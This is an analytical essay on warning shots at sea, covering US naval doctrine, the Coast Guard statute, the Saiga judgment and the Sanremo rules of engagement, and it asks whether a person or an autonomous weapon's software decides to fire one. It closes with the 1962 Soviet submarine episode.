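# Warning Shots as a Human Commander's Choice in Autonomous Weapon Engagements

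## What a warning shot is and who decides to fire it

A warning shot is a shot fired near a person, vessel, vehicle or aircraft and deliberately aimed to miss. The shooter wants the people being warned to stop, turn away or identify themselves before the situation escalates. Sailors call it a shot across the bows. Many armed forces let a commander order one. Others forbid warning shots in certain places, so nobody on the spot may choose to fire one.

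Some existing weapons, once switched on, can select a target and fire at it with no further action by an operator. Such a weapon could in principle also fire a warning shot, or skip it. Public military doctrine does not appear to contain any rule that specifically reserves the warning shot to a person in an autonomous weapon's firing procedure. It does contain a good deal about who may order a warning shot from a crewed ship and on what judgement, and any answer about who decides for autonomous weapons has to come largely from that material.

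### A signal fired from a gun

*The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022), a legal guide shared by the U.S. Navy, Marine Corps and Coast Guard, defines a warning shot as a signal, usually to warn an offending vessel to stop or manoeuvre in a particular way, or else risk harsher measures. It also states, without giving an argument, that under international law warning shots "do not constitute a use of force".

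A verbal warning has the same aim as a warning shot and can carry far more detail. A crew can use a radio or loudspeaker to state who they are, what they want and what will happen next, and the message itself can't hurt anyone. A verbal warning fails when the other side has no radio on, does not speak the language or cannot hear over an engine. A warning shot needs no shared language, but the other side learns from it only that somebody with a gun objects to what they are doing. It also uses live ammunition, which can injure people where it lands.

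Disabling fire is the next step up from warning shots at sea. The Navy defines it as controlled fire into the rudder or propulsion machinery of a vessel that refuses to comply, solely to stop it. It comes after the vessel has ignored oral warnings or warning shots, each qualified by "if practicable". The gunner now means to hit the vessel, but without harming the people aboard, who are only a few metres from where the rounds strike.

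A warning shot is harder to distinguish from an attack that misses. A burst that lands twenty metres ahead of a boat looks the same from the boat whether the gunner intended the gap or shot badly. The people under fire have to infer the shooter's intention, often at night and within seconds, from other signs: whether a siren or radio call came first, whether the next burst lands closer, and whether the ship that fired has shown its flag. The distinction matters legally because, on the Navy's account, a warning shot is not a use of force, while an attack on US forces is a "hostile act" that allows them to shoot back, wherever the rounds land.

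### The rules around the shot

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders or guidance that state when, where and how military units may use force. In the US system, the president, the secretary of defense and subordinate commanders use them to give deployed units guidance on the use of force. They also control the move from peacetime to combat and help staffs plan. ROE can be stricter than international law, because a government may have political reasons to forbid something the law allows. Some alliances and navies choose their ROE from a list. A retained rule is one that a higher level of command holds back until it chooses to release it, so a captain must ask before doing what the rule covers.

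Whatever else their orders contain, US commanders keep the right and the obligation to defend their unit and other US forces nearby. A response in self-defence must be both necessary and proportionate. It is necessary if no other effective means exists to counter the threat, and proportionate if its nature, intensity, scope and duration do not exceed what a decisive response requires.

A unit may respond to hostile intent before it is attacked. The Navy defines hostile intent as "the imminent threat of the use of force". Anyone from an admiral to a sailor on watch may judge whether a threat is imminent, based on all the facts and circumstances that US forces know at the time. Because a unit commander is responsible for defending the whole unit, the commander may limit how individual members defend themselves.

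Escalation of force means using the least harmful measure that may work, then harsher ones if it fails and time allows. The US rules for operations abroad include a mild version, under which units should warn forces that show hostile intent, if time and circumstances permit, to give them a chance to withdraw or stop. The rules for military work inside the United States are stricter, allowing only the minimum force and only as a last resort. Troops there may use deadly force only when lesser means have failed or they cannot reasonably use them.

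The Department of Defense's stricter domestic rules ban warning shots inside US territory and territorial seas, except to protect naval vessels, within set limits. A separate directive bans them for armed guards and other security personnel in the United States and, with exceptions for local law and agreements, abroad. The Handbook gives no reason for the bans, but a likely one is that a bullet fired to miss on land or in a harbour still comes down among people. A human still makes the choice under these rules, but it is someone senior who decides for every American base gate in advance, rather than the armed guard at the gate.

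An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 uses much the same definition. If an operator can watch the weapon and override or stop an engagement, the system is operator-supervised. "Engagement doctrine" can mean the written procedure for using a weapon or, on some warships, the conditions that the crew load into the combat system, which then applies them.

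The word "engage" fits warning shots badly, because engaging a target ordinarily means firing at it, and a warning shot is deliberately aimed elsewhere. If an autonomous gun fired a burst into the water ahead of a boat, it would not be obvious that it had "engaged" the boat. One could argue that the warning shot is the easiest part of the sequence to automate, since the Navy does not count it as force. But a warning shot is fired while someone is still making up their mind about the boat, which is an argument against automating it.

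### What the shot is for

The most obvious purpose of a warning shot is to convey an order. In the Navy's definition, that order is to stop or manoeuvre as directed, or risk worse. The order only works if the recipient understands it, and a gunshot conveys little by itself, so crews normally add lights, sirens and radio calls to make the meaning clear.

A warning shot can also test intent. The Handbook does not list this purpose, but it follows from how the Navy defines hostile intent. If the judgement depends on all the known facts, it includes how a boat responds to a burst landing in front of it, which is perhaps the most telling fact available. A lost fisherman will probably turn away, while an attacker will probably keep coming.

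The chance that a boat ignoring a warning shot is hostile depends heavily on how many harmless boats also ignore it, as some invented numbers show. Suppose 1,000 small boats come too close to a warship over some period, 10 of them mean harm, and 9 of those 10 ignore a warning shot. Suppose also that 30 percent of the 990 harmless boats carry on because the crew did not notice, did not understand, panicked or had a broken throttle. Then 297 harmless boats and 9 hostile ones are still approaching, so a boat that ignores the warning is hostile about 3 percent of the time. If only 1 percent of the harmless boats carry on, there are about 10 of them alongside the 9 attackers, and the figure rises to nearly half. The attackers behave the same way in both cases, but the test is better in the second because more harmless crews understand the signal. Whether they understand it depends on distance,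 weather, noise, language and what the local fishermen have learned to expect. An officer who treats a failure to stop as proof of hostility is assuming, perhaps without knowing it, that almost all harmless crews will respond.

The remaining purpose of a warning shot is to gain time before deadly force. The Navy comes close to saying this when it recommends a warning that gives the other side an opportunity to withdraw. Every measure that might work without killing anyone delays the point at which killing is the only option left, and the commander may learn something in the meantime. But the shot also takes time, and a fast boat covers several hundred metres while the crew fires and waits for a reaction. That is presumably why the recommendation applies only when time and circumstances permit, and why somebody has to decide whether they do.

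A warning shot may communicate an order clearly but reveal nothing about the intent of the person warned, as when a smuggler understands the order and flees anyway.

### Section 526, clause by clause

Section 526 of the U.S. Code's *Title 14—Coast Guard* governs stopping vessels for law enforcement, such as a smuggler's, and is unusually clear about who decides to fire a warning shot. Self-defence has its own rules.

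The opening clause requires that the vessel be "liable to seizure or examination", which depends on the law and on facts about the vessel. The vessel must also have failed to stop, either after an order or after pursuit by an authorised vessel or aircraft that has displayed its ensign, pennant or other insignia. Such a pursuit is enough even without an order.

If those conditions hold, "the individual in command or in charge" of the pursuing vessel or aircraft may fire at or into a boat that will not stop. Congress wrote "may", which permits the shot without requiring it, so the commander can instead keep following the boat or let it go.

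The next paragraph switches to "shall", making the warning mandatory. Before firing at or into the vessel, the individual in command or in charge must fire a gun as a warning signal. Congress did not specify the number of rounds, the calibre, the distance from the bow or the waiting time between the warning and firing at the vessel. It left those details to Coast Guard policy and to that individual.

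The warning gun is not required, however, if "that individual determines" that firing it would unreasonably endanger individuals or property in the vicinity of the vessel to be stopped. The commander must judge where the rounds might go and who is there, and then whether the danger is unreasonable, which can't be determined from a chart. The word "unreasonably" implies that some risk to bystanders is tolerable, so the commander has to weigh that risk against the purpose of the warning. Congress left this decision to one identified person on the scene.

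The section indemnifies the commander, and everyone acting under the commander's direction, against penalties and damages for firing under it. If the fire kills or wounds someone and the authorities arrest or prosecute the commander or a subordinate for it, the court must grant them bail immediately. These provisions presuppose a person who can be prosecuted and jailed.

The last subsection covers Coast Guard vessels and aircraft, as well as naval surface vessels and military aircraft with Coast Guard members assigned to them. It also covers other government craft on noncommercial service if the Coast Guard has tactical control and at least one of its members is assigned and conducting a Coast Guard mission aboard. This wording suggests that an uncrewed boat owned by the Coast Guard might qualify, while one borrowed from another agency probably would not, because no Coast Guard member would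 be aboard. Even for the Coast Guard's own boat, someone would still have to decide who is "in command or in charge" when there is no crew.

The safer reading of the section is that Congress assumed the commander would be human. In 2021 it replaced "person", a word that American statutes sometimes apply to companies, with "individual". It made the same change in the neighbouring section on special agents, which suggests that it was tidying the wording rather than thinking about machines.

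### How the commander got the discretion

The exception is recent. The section descends from a provision in the nineteenth-century Revised Statutes, and the version in force until 1988 let the person in command fire into a fleeing vessel only "after a gun has been fired by the Coast Guard vessel or aircraft". Congress rewrote the section in 1988 and extended it beyond the Coast Guard's own craft, but a commander who chose to fire into a vessel still had to fire a warning gun first, whatever the circumstances.

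A chase in 1980 shows the older rule at sea. Laliberte (2025), a retired Coast Guard captain, describes it in *Drug Smuggler Thomas E and the Service's first "Use of Disabling Fire" since Prohibition*. On the evening of 8 October, the cutter *Point Francis* picked up a contact north of Cay Sal Bank, between Florida and Cuba, and about half an hour later identified it through a night scope as a 50-foot lobster boat, the *Thomas E*. The cutter switched on its running lights, blue light and siren and ordered the boat by radio and loudspeaker to stop. The *Thomas E* put out its lights and turned south.

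Before anyone had fired a shot, that turn convinced the cutter's commanding officer, Lieutenant (junior grade) Kim Kryzwicki, that the boat was carrying contraband. Kryzwicki tried flooding the pilot house with a fire hose, then fired several bursts from a .50 calibre machine gun across the bow, then tried three times to foul the propeller with a line, but none of it worked. At 6:02 the next morning, more than nine hours after the first order, the cutter opened fire again, and the gunner gradually moved the fire from the water into the forward hull at the waterline. The boat kept going. Kryzwicki ordered fire into the stern, smoke rose from the exhaust, and someone came on deck waving a white flag. The gun had fired 55 rounds. The boarding party found three people and more than 27,000 pounds of marijuana, and the cutter's crew had to pump out a flooded engine room.

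The warning bursts failed because the smugglers understood them and chose not to stop. The warnings gave the smugglers more time, but the cutter could spare it because it was nearly three times as fast as their boat. Laliberte adds that in the preceding seven and a half years the Coast Guard had seized 362 vessels in its drug campaign without needing disabling fire, so lesser measures usually sufficed. He does not say how many of those vessels stopped because of a warning shot.

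The rounds fired into the forward hull at the bow waterline don't meet the Navy's present definition of disabling fire, which is fire into the rudder or propulsion equipment. Section 526 is broader because it covers firing "at or into" the vessel. Current doctrine therefore allows less than the statute would, as ROE often do.

Open water made it easy to fire a warning that night, but in a crowded anchorage the same burst might have hit another boat. Congress took up this problem in 2004. In its report to the U.S. House of Representatives on the *Coast Guard and Maritime Transportation Act of 2004* (2004), the conference committee explained that crews generally fire warning shots near a vessel rather than at it, so the shots can endanger others in congested waters or near shore. Disabling fire is aimed at one particular vessel, and the committee concluded that it "does not present a risk to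 others". It offered no figures for this. The comparison with warning shots is reasonable, but the claim of no risk is too strong, because rounds aimed at a moving outboard engine sometimes miss or ricochet, and the claim doesn't count the people aboard the target vessel.

Another statute already allowed the Coast Guard to use all necessary force to stop a vessel, including disabling fire, but the indemnity applied only if a warning shot had come first. A commander in a busy harbour therefore had to choose between firing a warning shot that might hit a bystander, going straight to disabling fire and risking a lawsuit without indemnity, and letting the suspect escape.

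In the *Coast Guard and Maritime Transportation Act of 2004*, the U.S. Congress let a commander skip the warning shot only when firing it would create unreasonable danger. The subsection's heading, "Repeal of requirement to fire warning shot", is misleading because the warning remains the default. The conferees had written of cases where a warning shot is "dangerous or impracticable", but the exception covers only danger. It does not cover a commander who skips the warning because the gun has jammed or the boat is about to reach foreign waters.

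The 2004 amendment that allowed the commander to forgo the warning also made firing it explicitly the commander's duty for the first time, a change the conferees did not remark on. The old text set a condition that a gun be fired "by the authorized vessel or authorized aircraft", whereas under the new text the individual in command "shall fire a gun". This makes no practical difference on a crewed cutter, but it might matter a good deal with an automated gun. A gun that fired a warning by itself would easily fit the old text, but under the present text a lawyer would have to argue that the commander had fired it through the machine.

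The new discretion lets a commander shift risk from bystanders to the people aboard a fleeing boat. Skipping the warning shot removes the danger that it will hit a bystander, but it also takes away the last signal before bullets enter the hull. The people aboard may still have heard the siren and loudspeaker, and Coast Guard policy keeps warning shots as the normal step before disabling fire. Even so, a commander who skips the shot is deciding whose danger counts for more, with incomplete knowledge of who is aboard or nearby.

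In the same act, Congress required the Commandant of the Coast Guard to report every year on each case in which a vessel or aircraft fired without the warning signal, including the location, circumstances and consequences. Congress repealed that requirement in 2010, according to a note in the U.S. Code (2013), but commanders kept the discretion long after the reporting ended. A public series of such reports would have been about the best evidence available on how people actually make this choice.

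### The order of steps in international law

The nearest thing to an international answer comes from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), which decided the M/V *Saiga* (No. 2) case in 1999. The *Saiga* was a small oil tanker, flying the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, that sold fuel to fishing boats off West Africa. On 28 October 1997, a Guinean patrol boat attacked and arrested it.

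ITLOS (1999) set out the normal practice for stopping a ship at sea. The pursuer first orders the ship to stop, using internationally recognised sound or visual signals. If that does not work, the pursuer may take other measures, including firing shots across the bow. It may use force only as a last resort, after these measures fail, and even then it must issue an appropriate warning and make every effort not to endanger life. The judges treated this as long-standing law, citing the *I'm Alone*, a dispute between Canada and the United States that ended in 1935, and the *Red Crusader*, a Danish–British inquiry of 1962. They found the same principle in a 1995 agreement on fish stocks, which requires inspectors to avoid force except where their safety or an obstruction of their duties makes it necessary.

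Guinea's officers fired live ammunition at the tanker *Saiga* from a fast-moving patrol boat without giving any of the required signals and warnings, according to ITLOS in its *Summary of the Judgment of 1 July 1999* (1999). The tanker was almost fully laden, low in the water and capable of 10 knots at most, so they could have boarded it without much difficulty. Once aboard, they met no resistance but fired indiscriminately on deck and used gunfire to stop the engine. Two people were severely injured. Guinea first argued that the tanker had tried to sink the patrol boat, and later that the danger came from the tanker's waves. The judges held that no circumstances could excuse firing at the ship without warning. They awarded about 2.1 million US dollars plus interest, most of it for the cargo, the damage and the lost use of the ship. For the injuries themselves, including pain and suffering,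 they awarded one man 25,000 dollars and the other 10,000.

Two features of the Tribunal's sequence bear on the American exception. Shots across the bow are among the steps that come before force, which fits the Navy's view that a warning shot is not force, though the judges did not put it in those terms. The shots are also optional, since the pursuer must warn the other ship but need not fire to do so. A commander in a crowded harbour who uses siren, light and loudspeaker instead of warning shots would seem to stay within the sequence, provided the warning reaches the other ship. This is an interpretation of the judgment that the *Saiga* case did not test, because the Guinean officers gave no warning of any kind.

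The judges were far less specific than Congress about who decides to fire. They wrote of the pursuing vessel, and they held a state responsible. Their sequence does not require a human to choose when to fire the shot across the bow, though nothing suggests that in 1999 they imagined anything other than a human making that choice.

Parts of the procedure look easy to automate. Radar can detect that a boat has not slowed down, a recording can order it to stop in six languages, and a stabilised gun may well place a burst ahead of the bow more precisely than a sailor could in the eight-foot seas off Cay Sal Bank. It is much less clear how a machine would interpret the word "unreasonably", or respond to a crew that may not have understood. Which parts of this decision can a force give to a machine, and which does a rule assign to a person?

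## The Sanremo and Newport handbooks on rules of engagement

Rules of engagement (ROE) would be the natural place for a force to require that humans decide whether to fire warning shots. Real ROE are mostly classified, which makes them hard to study or teach. At the U.S. Naval War College, Dennis Mandsager found that foreign officers often arrived knowing little about ROE, or knowing secret national rules they could not discuss.

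The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew et al., 2009) is an unclassified menu of numbered rules from which a country or coalition can assemble its own set. Members of the British, Canadian and Australian forces helped write it, and the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo, Italy, published it after three years of drafting and classroom trials. It is not binding on any government. It has rules for land mines, satellites and computer networks, but none specifically for uncrewed or autonomous weapons.

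International Law Studies, a journal of the Naval War College, later published the *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook* (2022) as a special issue. Its stated purpose is much the same as the Sanremo handbook's, to help users develop national and multinational ROE for training, exercises, war games and operations. The abstract mentions neither warning shots nor autonomous systems, but it is too short to show what the rules cover or whether they keep or replace the 2009 wording on warning shots.

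### A permission of its own

Cole and colleagues keep warning shots apart from other warnings, such as radio calls, and from disabling fire. Their Series 23 gives drafters four options:

- **23A** prohibits warning shots.
- **23B** permits them near particular elements, which the drafter must specify.
- **23C** permits them to compel compliance with particular instructions, which the drafter must also specify.
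- **23D** permits them outright.

The letters from E to Z are spare, so drafters can add rules that the handbook lacks.

The choice between 23B and 23C affects what a captain has to establish before firing. Under 23B, the captain must know that the boat ahead is one of the specified elements. Under 23C, the captain must already have given the boat an instruction to obey.

If the ROE do not address a measure, commanders must assume that they have no authority to use it beyond self-defence. Yet ROE do not have to include Series 23. The handbook only advises drafters to consider it for land, maritime and air operations, and for tasks such as peacekeeping, evacuations and stopping ships at sea. A drafter who forgets Series 23 therefore withholds authority for warning shots unintentionally. The compulsory series on warnings does not provide this authority, because a note there refers readers to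 Series 23 for warning shots.

Permission to use deadly force might not cover warning shots. It includes all lesser degrees of force that the law allows, but if a warning shot is not a use of force, as the U.S. Navy maintains, it is hard to call it a lesser degree of force. Drafters can avoid this problem by including a rule from Series 23, as the handbook's sample order does.

### Holding a rule back

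A senior commander may accept warning shots in principle but still want to approve their use first. To retain the rule, drafters add a line beneath it naming the level of command that must approve its use. The approval can cover one case, or a set period, area or mission.

Three standard messages carry these decisions. A commander sends a request (ROEREQ) explaining why a rule is needed and what will happen without it. Higher headquarters grants or refuses it in an authorisation (ROEAUTH). The commander then puts the rule into effect with an implementing message (ROEIMP). Commanders may add restrictions or withhold something headquarters has authorised, but they can't loosen the rules they receive. Each message lists every rule in force, so a captain needs only the latest one.

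In the sample order, a fictional coalition enforces United Nations sanctions at sea. Cole and colleagues give its ships rule 23C without reserving it for a higher commander, so captains may fire warning shots to compel compliance with the sanctions. The commander of the operation retains authority over disabling fire, and the commander of the multinational force retains authority over boardings without the consent of the ship's master. Cole and colleagues don't explain this arrangement, but it is sensible, because a mistaken warning shot does less harm than mistaken disabling fire and a captain may have little time to ask for permission.

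Another sample compares four imaginary nations in one force. Nation A's ships may fire warning shots only with permission from higher authority, Nation C's may not fire them at all, and Nation B's and Nation D's need no special permission. Nation B, however, has no permission for disabling fire, so outside self-defence its captains can fire a warning shot to threaten a boat with harsher measures but can't take the usual next step.

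### When self-defence takes over

Series 23 regulates warning shots "other than in self-defence", so different guidance applies once a boat appears to threaten an imminent attack. In Appendix 5, on escalation of force, Cole and colleagues write that force must always be graduated when time and circumstances permit. They expect troops to try warnings or warning shots before anything more harmful, partly to gain time.

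The Sanremo handbook's appendix on hostile intent lists warning shots among the measures that may help reveal what an approaching force intends. Others include radio queries, noise signals and changing course to see whether the other vessel keeps up its attack profile. The handbook states this purpose explicitly, while the U.S. Navy's legal guide only implies it. It adds that a failure to respond may demonstrate hostile intent, depending on the circumstances, but that no checklist can settle the matter.

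Appendix 5 also allows ROE to prohibit warning shots "for operational reasons", without giving an example. It adds that ROE and escalation procedures do not limit the right of self-defence, subject to any restrictions in the self-defence rules. It is therefore unclear whether a captain under a general ban may still fire a warning shot at a threatening boat. Rule 23A alone probably doesn't forbid it, because Series 23 does not cover self-defence. A drafter who wants the ban to cover self-defence would do better to write it into the self-defence rules, which have a space for exceptions. The crew would then have to go straight from sirens and loudspeakers to aimed fire.

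The handbook's model card for soldiers tells them to shout a warning if time permits and, if they have to open fire, to "fire only aimed shots". It does not mention warning shots.

### Where American forces may fire them

*Rules of Engagement*, a chapter in a 2020 handbook for US military lawyers, describes the opposite default in the US Standing Rules of Engagement (SROE), which took effect on 13 June 2005. Unless supplemental measures restrict them, commanders may generally use any available weapon or tactic, and reasonable force, to accomplish a mission. The SROE are also less strict about de-escalation. Forces should try it if time and circumstances permit, "but de-escalation is not required".

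The SROE apply to all US military operations abroad and to the air and maritime defence of the United States. The section on maritime operations is classified, so any standing guidance it gives captains on warning shots is not public. The general default suggests that a US warship abroad may fire warning shots unless a superior has restricted their use. This inference does not extend to armed guards, because a separate ban generally still applies to them overseas.

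A case from 2008 is at least consistent with it. *US Navy Security Team Warns Would Be Attackers* (2008), from the U.S. military command for Africa (AFRICOM), describes how a security team aboard the USNS *John Lenthall* fired near two small boats on 23 September after they kept approaching despite other defensive measures. The rounds struck the water about 50 yards from the closer boat, and both boats turned away. The shots worked as an order, but they did not show who was in the boats. The command's headline calls the crews would-be attackers, though harmless fishermen would probably have turned away too.

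A Navy message of 15 September 2007, "Use of warning shots against surface waterborne threats", deals with the exception to the Pentagon's ban on warning shots that allows them to protect naval vessels inside the United States. Integrated Publishing's *Master At Arms*, a copy of a Navy manual for training its security force, cites the message.

According to the manual, sailors may fire warning shots from rifles and crew-served weapons in the territorial seas and internal waters of the United States and its possessions. The guidance covers naval vessels, supply and chartered ships, harbour security boats, picket boats and piers under Navy control, while units under Coast Guard control follow Coast Guard policy. A sailor on a pier might therefore be allowed to fire a warning shot into the water ahead of a suspicious boat, even though a guard at the base gate is not allowed to fire one at a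 suspicious car.

The reasoning, which Integrated Publishing also reproduces, is that sailors on watch need to find out quickly what an approaching vessel intends and have few tools for it beyond whistles, flares, bullhorns and radios. A warning shot is another, but they should fire one only if they have no other reasonable way to judge intent without increasing the danger. It is the last step before deadly force, though they may use deadly force against an attacking boat without firing a warning shot first.

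The manual says a warning shot is not deadly force "when correctly employed". But the Navy's definition of deadly force, which Integrated Publishing gives elsewhere, includes force that a person should know creates a substantial risk of death or serious injury. A burst aimed to miss one boat in a crowded harbour could meet that definition if another boat lies behind it. Whether the shot counts as deadly force then depends on how well the shooter judged what was behind the first boat.

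The manual's other claim is that failing to heed a warning shot is "usually a clear indication of hostile intent". It offers no figures. The claim holds only if nearly every harmless crew responds to the warning, as the previous section illustrated with invented numbers. That may be true beside an American naval base with patrol boats and posted warnings, but it is a riskier assumption off a foreign fishing village. If an engineer built the assumption into a weapon as a fixed rule, the weapon would apply it wherever it was used.

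### An illustration: rule 23C as a group of settings

Suppose a coalition is enforcing an arms embargo. Its ROE include rule 23C, completed to permit warning shots to compel compliance with instructions to stop for inspection. The task force commander retains the rule. This example is invented except for the rule's structure. One patrol vessel carries a machine gun on a stabilised mount, with software that can track a boat, aim ahead of it and fire. Before the vessel sails, an officer and an engineer must turn the rule into settings.

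| Setting | What the ROE supply | What the officer and engineer must add |
|---|---|---|
| Warning shots on or off | Off until the task force commander releases the rule | How the system recognises a genuine release |
| Area and time | Any limits in the commander's approval | What happens if the approval expires during a chase |
| Purpose | To make a vessel stop for inspection | How the system knows that the crew received the order |
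| Non-compliance | Nothing precise | How much slowing or turning counts as obeying |
| The burst | Nothing | Number of rounds, distance from the bow, and what must not lie behind |
| Choice of moment | Nothing | Whether an officer or the software decides to fire |
| If the boat continues | No permission for disabling fire under 23C | A stop, so that the system does not escalate by itself |

The blanks are mostly deliberate. Cole and colleagues write that ROE are not for giving tactical instructions, and they leave the tactical use of approved rules to "command judgment". A gunner at sea can fill in the blanks while looking at the boat, but software needs them filled in beforehand, so an engineer may end up choosing a minimum distance or waiting time that no commander has considered.

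In established practice, a signal to stop comes before any shot. MARSEC COE (2021), a maritime security centre, gives this sequence, as did the judges in the *Saiga* case. The software can easily record that it sent the signal, but recording whether the crew heard or understood it is much harder.

Now suppose the commander releases the rule at 06:00 for twelve hours, within a marked area. At 14:00 a cargo dhow ignores an order to stop. The officer and engineer could have set up the gun in any of these ways:

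- The gun fires a warning burst only when the officer of the watch orders it.
- The software announces a burst and fires after ten seconds unless the officer stops it.
- The software fires as soon as the dhow meets the programmed conditions, and informs the officer afterwards.

All three are compatible with 23C, under which "firing of warning shots" to compel compliance "is permitted", because the rule does not specify who fires them. The American statute on stopping vessels, by contrast, assigns the warning gun to "the individual in command or in charge".

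The Sanremo handbook arguably assumes a human shooter. It defines a warning shot partly by the shooter's intent, as a signal "not intended to cause damage or injury", and it relies on command judgement throughout. The assumption is plausible for 2009, but it does not rule out the third setup, because a commander could claim to have exercised that judgement when choosing the automatic setting in advance.

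Retaining the rule doesn't guarantee that a human considers each vessel either. If the task force commander approves warning shots case by case, they consider each vessel, though perhaps from hundreds of miles away and with only the information that the patrol vessel sends. If the commander approves warning shots for a twelve-hour period, they have considered the area and the period but not the dhow. Both are valid ways to release a retained rule, but they leave very different decisions to the machine.

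A drafter could fix this by adding one sentence under an unused rule number, such as 23E: "An automated system may fire a warning shot only when (SPECIFY person) orders that shot." The same sentence could go in an amplifying line under 23C. A coalition that preferred automatic warnings could write a rule allowing them without an order, so that someone would at least have explicitly approved them.

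The on-off setting could also block warning shots in self-defence, which 23C does not govern. The engineer might lock the gun's warning-shot function until the rule takes effect at 06:00. If a boat seems about to attack at 05:30, the crew should consider warning shots under Appendix 5 when time permits, but the mounted gun could fire only at the boat. The lock would make the rule stricter than its drafters made it, in the situation where a milder option matters most. The officer needs a separate way to order a warning in self-defence.

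A blank or lost message can also make two ships in the same coalition behave in opposite ways. Under the Sanremo approach, if radio jamming blocks the commander's release, the gun should fire no warning shots outside self-defence. An American engineer used to the permissive default might instead treat the absence of a restriction as consent.

### Rules for machines and rules under stress

Vestner (2024), in *Rules of Engagement as Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence*, proposes using rules of engagement (ROE) to regulate military AI. He argues that international law applies to military AI but gives no specific guidance on it, so armed forces need a framework that helps them apply the law. He examines the core instruments that forces use to prepare and conduct operations, and concludes that ROE suit the task because they are holistic, specific, and concrete yet flexible.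 He thinks they could be particularly useful for regulating human control and how people and machines work together.

The dhow example gives him a good deal of support. ROE already have named authorities, limits of time and place, and a procedure for requesting changes. A coalition could introduce the imaginary rule 23E by message during an operation, without waiting for a treaty or a redesigned gun. The Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* summarises Pentagon policy, which already requires people who authorise, direct or operate autonomous weapons to follow the applicable ROE. The duty falls on those people, which is one reason to write down which of them decides on a warning shot.

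Mark Martins, a US Army lawyer, had earlier raised the opposite objection in *Rules of Engagement for Land Forces* (1994), arguing that rules written like legislation fail under stress. A frightened soldier does what his training has made habitual rather than working through clauses and exceptions, so Martins wanted armies to focus on a few simple principles and repeated practice.

Integrated Publishing's *Continuum Of Force* reproduces two Navy scales of force for sentries, one with six steps from "professional presence" to lethal force and the other with five. Neither includes a warning shot, which sailors must look up in the separate 2007 message. A lawyer with time can reconcile all three, but a young sentry watching a speedboat approach at night will probably remember at most one.

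Martins's objection partly disappears when a machine applies the rules, because software does not panic or forget an exception. A program can check the area, the time and the release message in every encounter, however fast the boat. But rules written like legislation also depend on sensible readers, and the Sanremo samples contain errors that such readers would have to correct. In the table comparing the four nations, the permission to fire warning shots appears under the number 23A, which elsewhere in the handbook is the prohibition. In the sample authorisation message, the opening paragraph names rule 20C, while the list below it grants 20D. An officer would notice either mistake and work out what the drafter meant, but a program that relied on the rule number could treat a permission as a prohibition.

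These are small slips in a training text, and a careful engineer would check for them. Ambiguous rules are harder to handle. A human gunner who is unsure whether a slight turn counts as compliance can wait, ask or try the loudspeaker again. The software will follow a choice someone made months earlier, possibly without realising they were making one. Vestner's proposal therefore works best if drafters write the rules for the machine and the people around it together, and test them on difficult cases before an operation. Cole and colleagues already recommend scenario-based training for human forces, so the idea would not be new to ROE drafters.

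Martins's objection still applies most strongly to the officer who has ten seconds to stop a burst. In that time the officer has to remember whether the rule is in force, judge whether the dhow is turning, look for boats behind it and decide whether the software has made a mistake. If the officer does nothing, the gun fires. Practice might make this manageable for the officer, but the dhow's crew will not have trained for it.

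## Misread warnings: a Soviet submarine in 1962 and a Baghdad checkpoint in 2005

People who receive a warning usually have not seen the rules behind it. The crew of the imaginary dhow would have to work out, from a burst in the water, the rules an officer and an engineer had set in advance. Real crews and drivers have had the same problem. In October 1962, American destroyers dropped small explosives near a submerged Soviet submarine to tell it to surface, and officers aboard took them for an attack. In March 2005, American soldiers in Baghdad fired on a car whose driver, they said, had ignored warning shots. They killed Nicola Calipari, an Italian intelligence officer who had just freed a hostage.

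### A signal the Pentagon devised in a day

President Kennedy announced a naval quarantine of Cuba on 22 October 1962. A destroyer can hail a merchant ship by radio or lamp, but it has few ways to talk to a submarine under water. On 23 October, a vice admiral told Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, that practice depth charges would be the most effective signal, according to a National Security Archive chronology. These charges were about the size of hand grenades (Burr and Blanton, 2002, *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*). Kennedy was worried enough to call the Pentagon that day and forbid depth-charge attacks to force a submarine to the surface. After talking to McNamara, he allowed "noise type" attacks with practice charges that were unlikely to do damage, according to Pentagon journals cited by the National Security Archive.

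Secretary of State Dean Rusk (1962), in *Telegram 987 to Moscow, October 24*, set out for the Soviet government how American forces would signal an unidentified submarine to surface. They would drop four or five "harmless explosive sound signals", perhaps with a sonar code meaning "rise to surface". The submarine was then to surface on an easterly course.

Kennedy's advisers discussed the plan on the morning of 24 October, according to a transcript published by the National Security Archive. Alexis Johnson of the State Department had sent the notice the night before but had received no acknowledgement, although the Soviet foreign ministry had promptly returned the quarantine proclamation itself. Johnson thought the signals added to a standard practice that the Soviets accepted, but McNamara told him that the procedure was new and that he had asked for it only the day before. McNamara also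 doubted that a Soviet crew could interpret the sonar code, so he concluded that "it is the depth charge that is the warning notice".

A crew that had missed the notice would therefore hear only explosions. The Americans also wanted to put the crew under pressure. McNamara explained a few minutes later that helicopters would harass the submarine and move it out of the area "by the pressure of potential destruction". It is hard to use the same explosions both to assure a crew that they are safe and to warn them that they may soon be killed.

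Kennedy asked at what point the Navy would attack a submarine that did not surface, and said he would much prefer the first target to be a merchant ship. McNamara thought it extremely dangerous to defer an attack, because the submarine might sink an American ship first. He had little confidence in the plan if they restricted "the commander on the site in any way". By then Kennedy had limited the type of charge, but it seems the captains could still choose when to drop it.

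### What the submarine's crew had been told

B-59 was one of four diesel submarines that had left the Kola Bay on 1 October, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. The Americans did not know about the torpedoes.

Accounts conflict on whether the crew knew about the signal. Soviet submarine commanders have said in interviews that they never received the message about it, according to the National Security Archive (2012). But the Archive's chronology cites the American naval veteran Peter Huchthausen for the claim that headquarters informed the submarines on 25 October. Peace News, an antiwar newspaper, also writes that the message reached B-59 before it dived that day. In Huchthausen's version, the officers at first believed they were under attack even though they knew the Americans would use practice charges. If he is right, people told about a warning signal in advance may still fail to recognise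 it.

The destroyer *Beale* dropped practice charges at 16:59 on 27 October and tried sonar, but the submarine did not respond. Half an hour later, the *Cony* dropped five hand grenades, which the notice to Moscow had not mentioned. B-59 surfaced at 20:50. An American report on the air patrols, which the National Security Archive (2022) lists, says sonar operators heard hatches slam shut after the charges exploded, "leaving no doubt that we had a submarine contact". The reaction confirmed that a submarine was there, but not what its captain intended.

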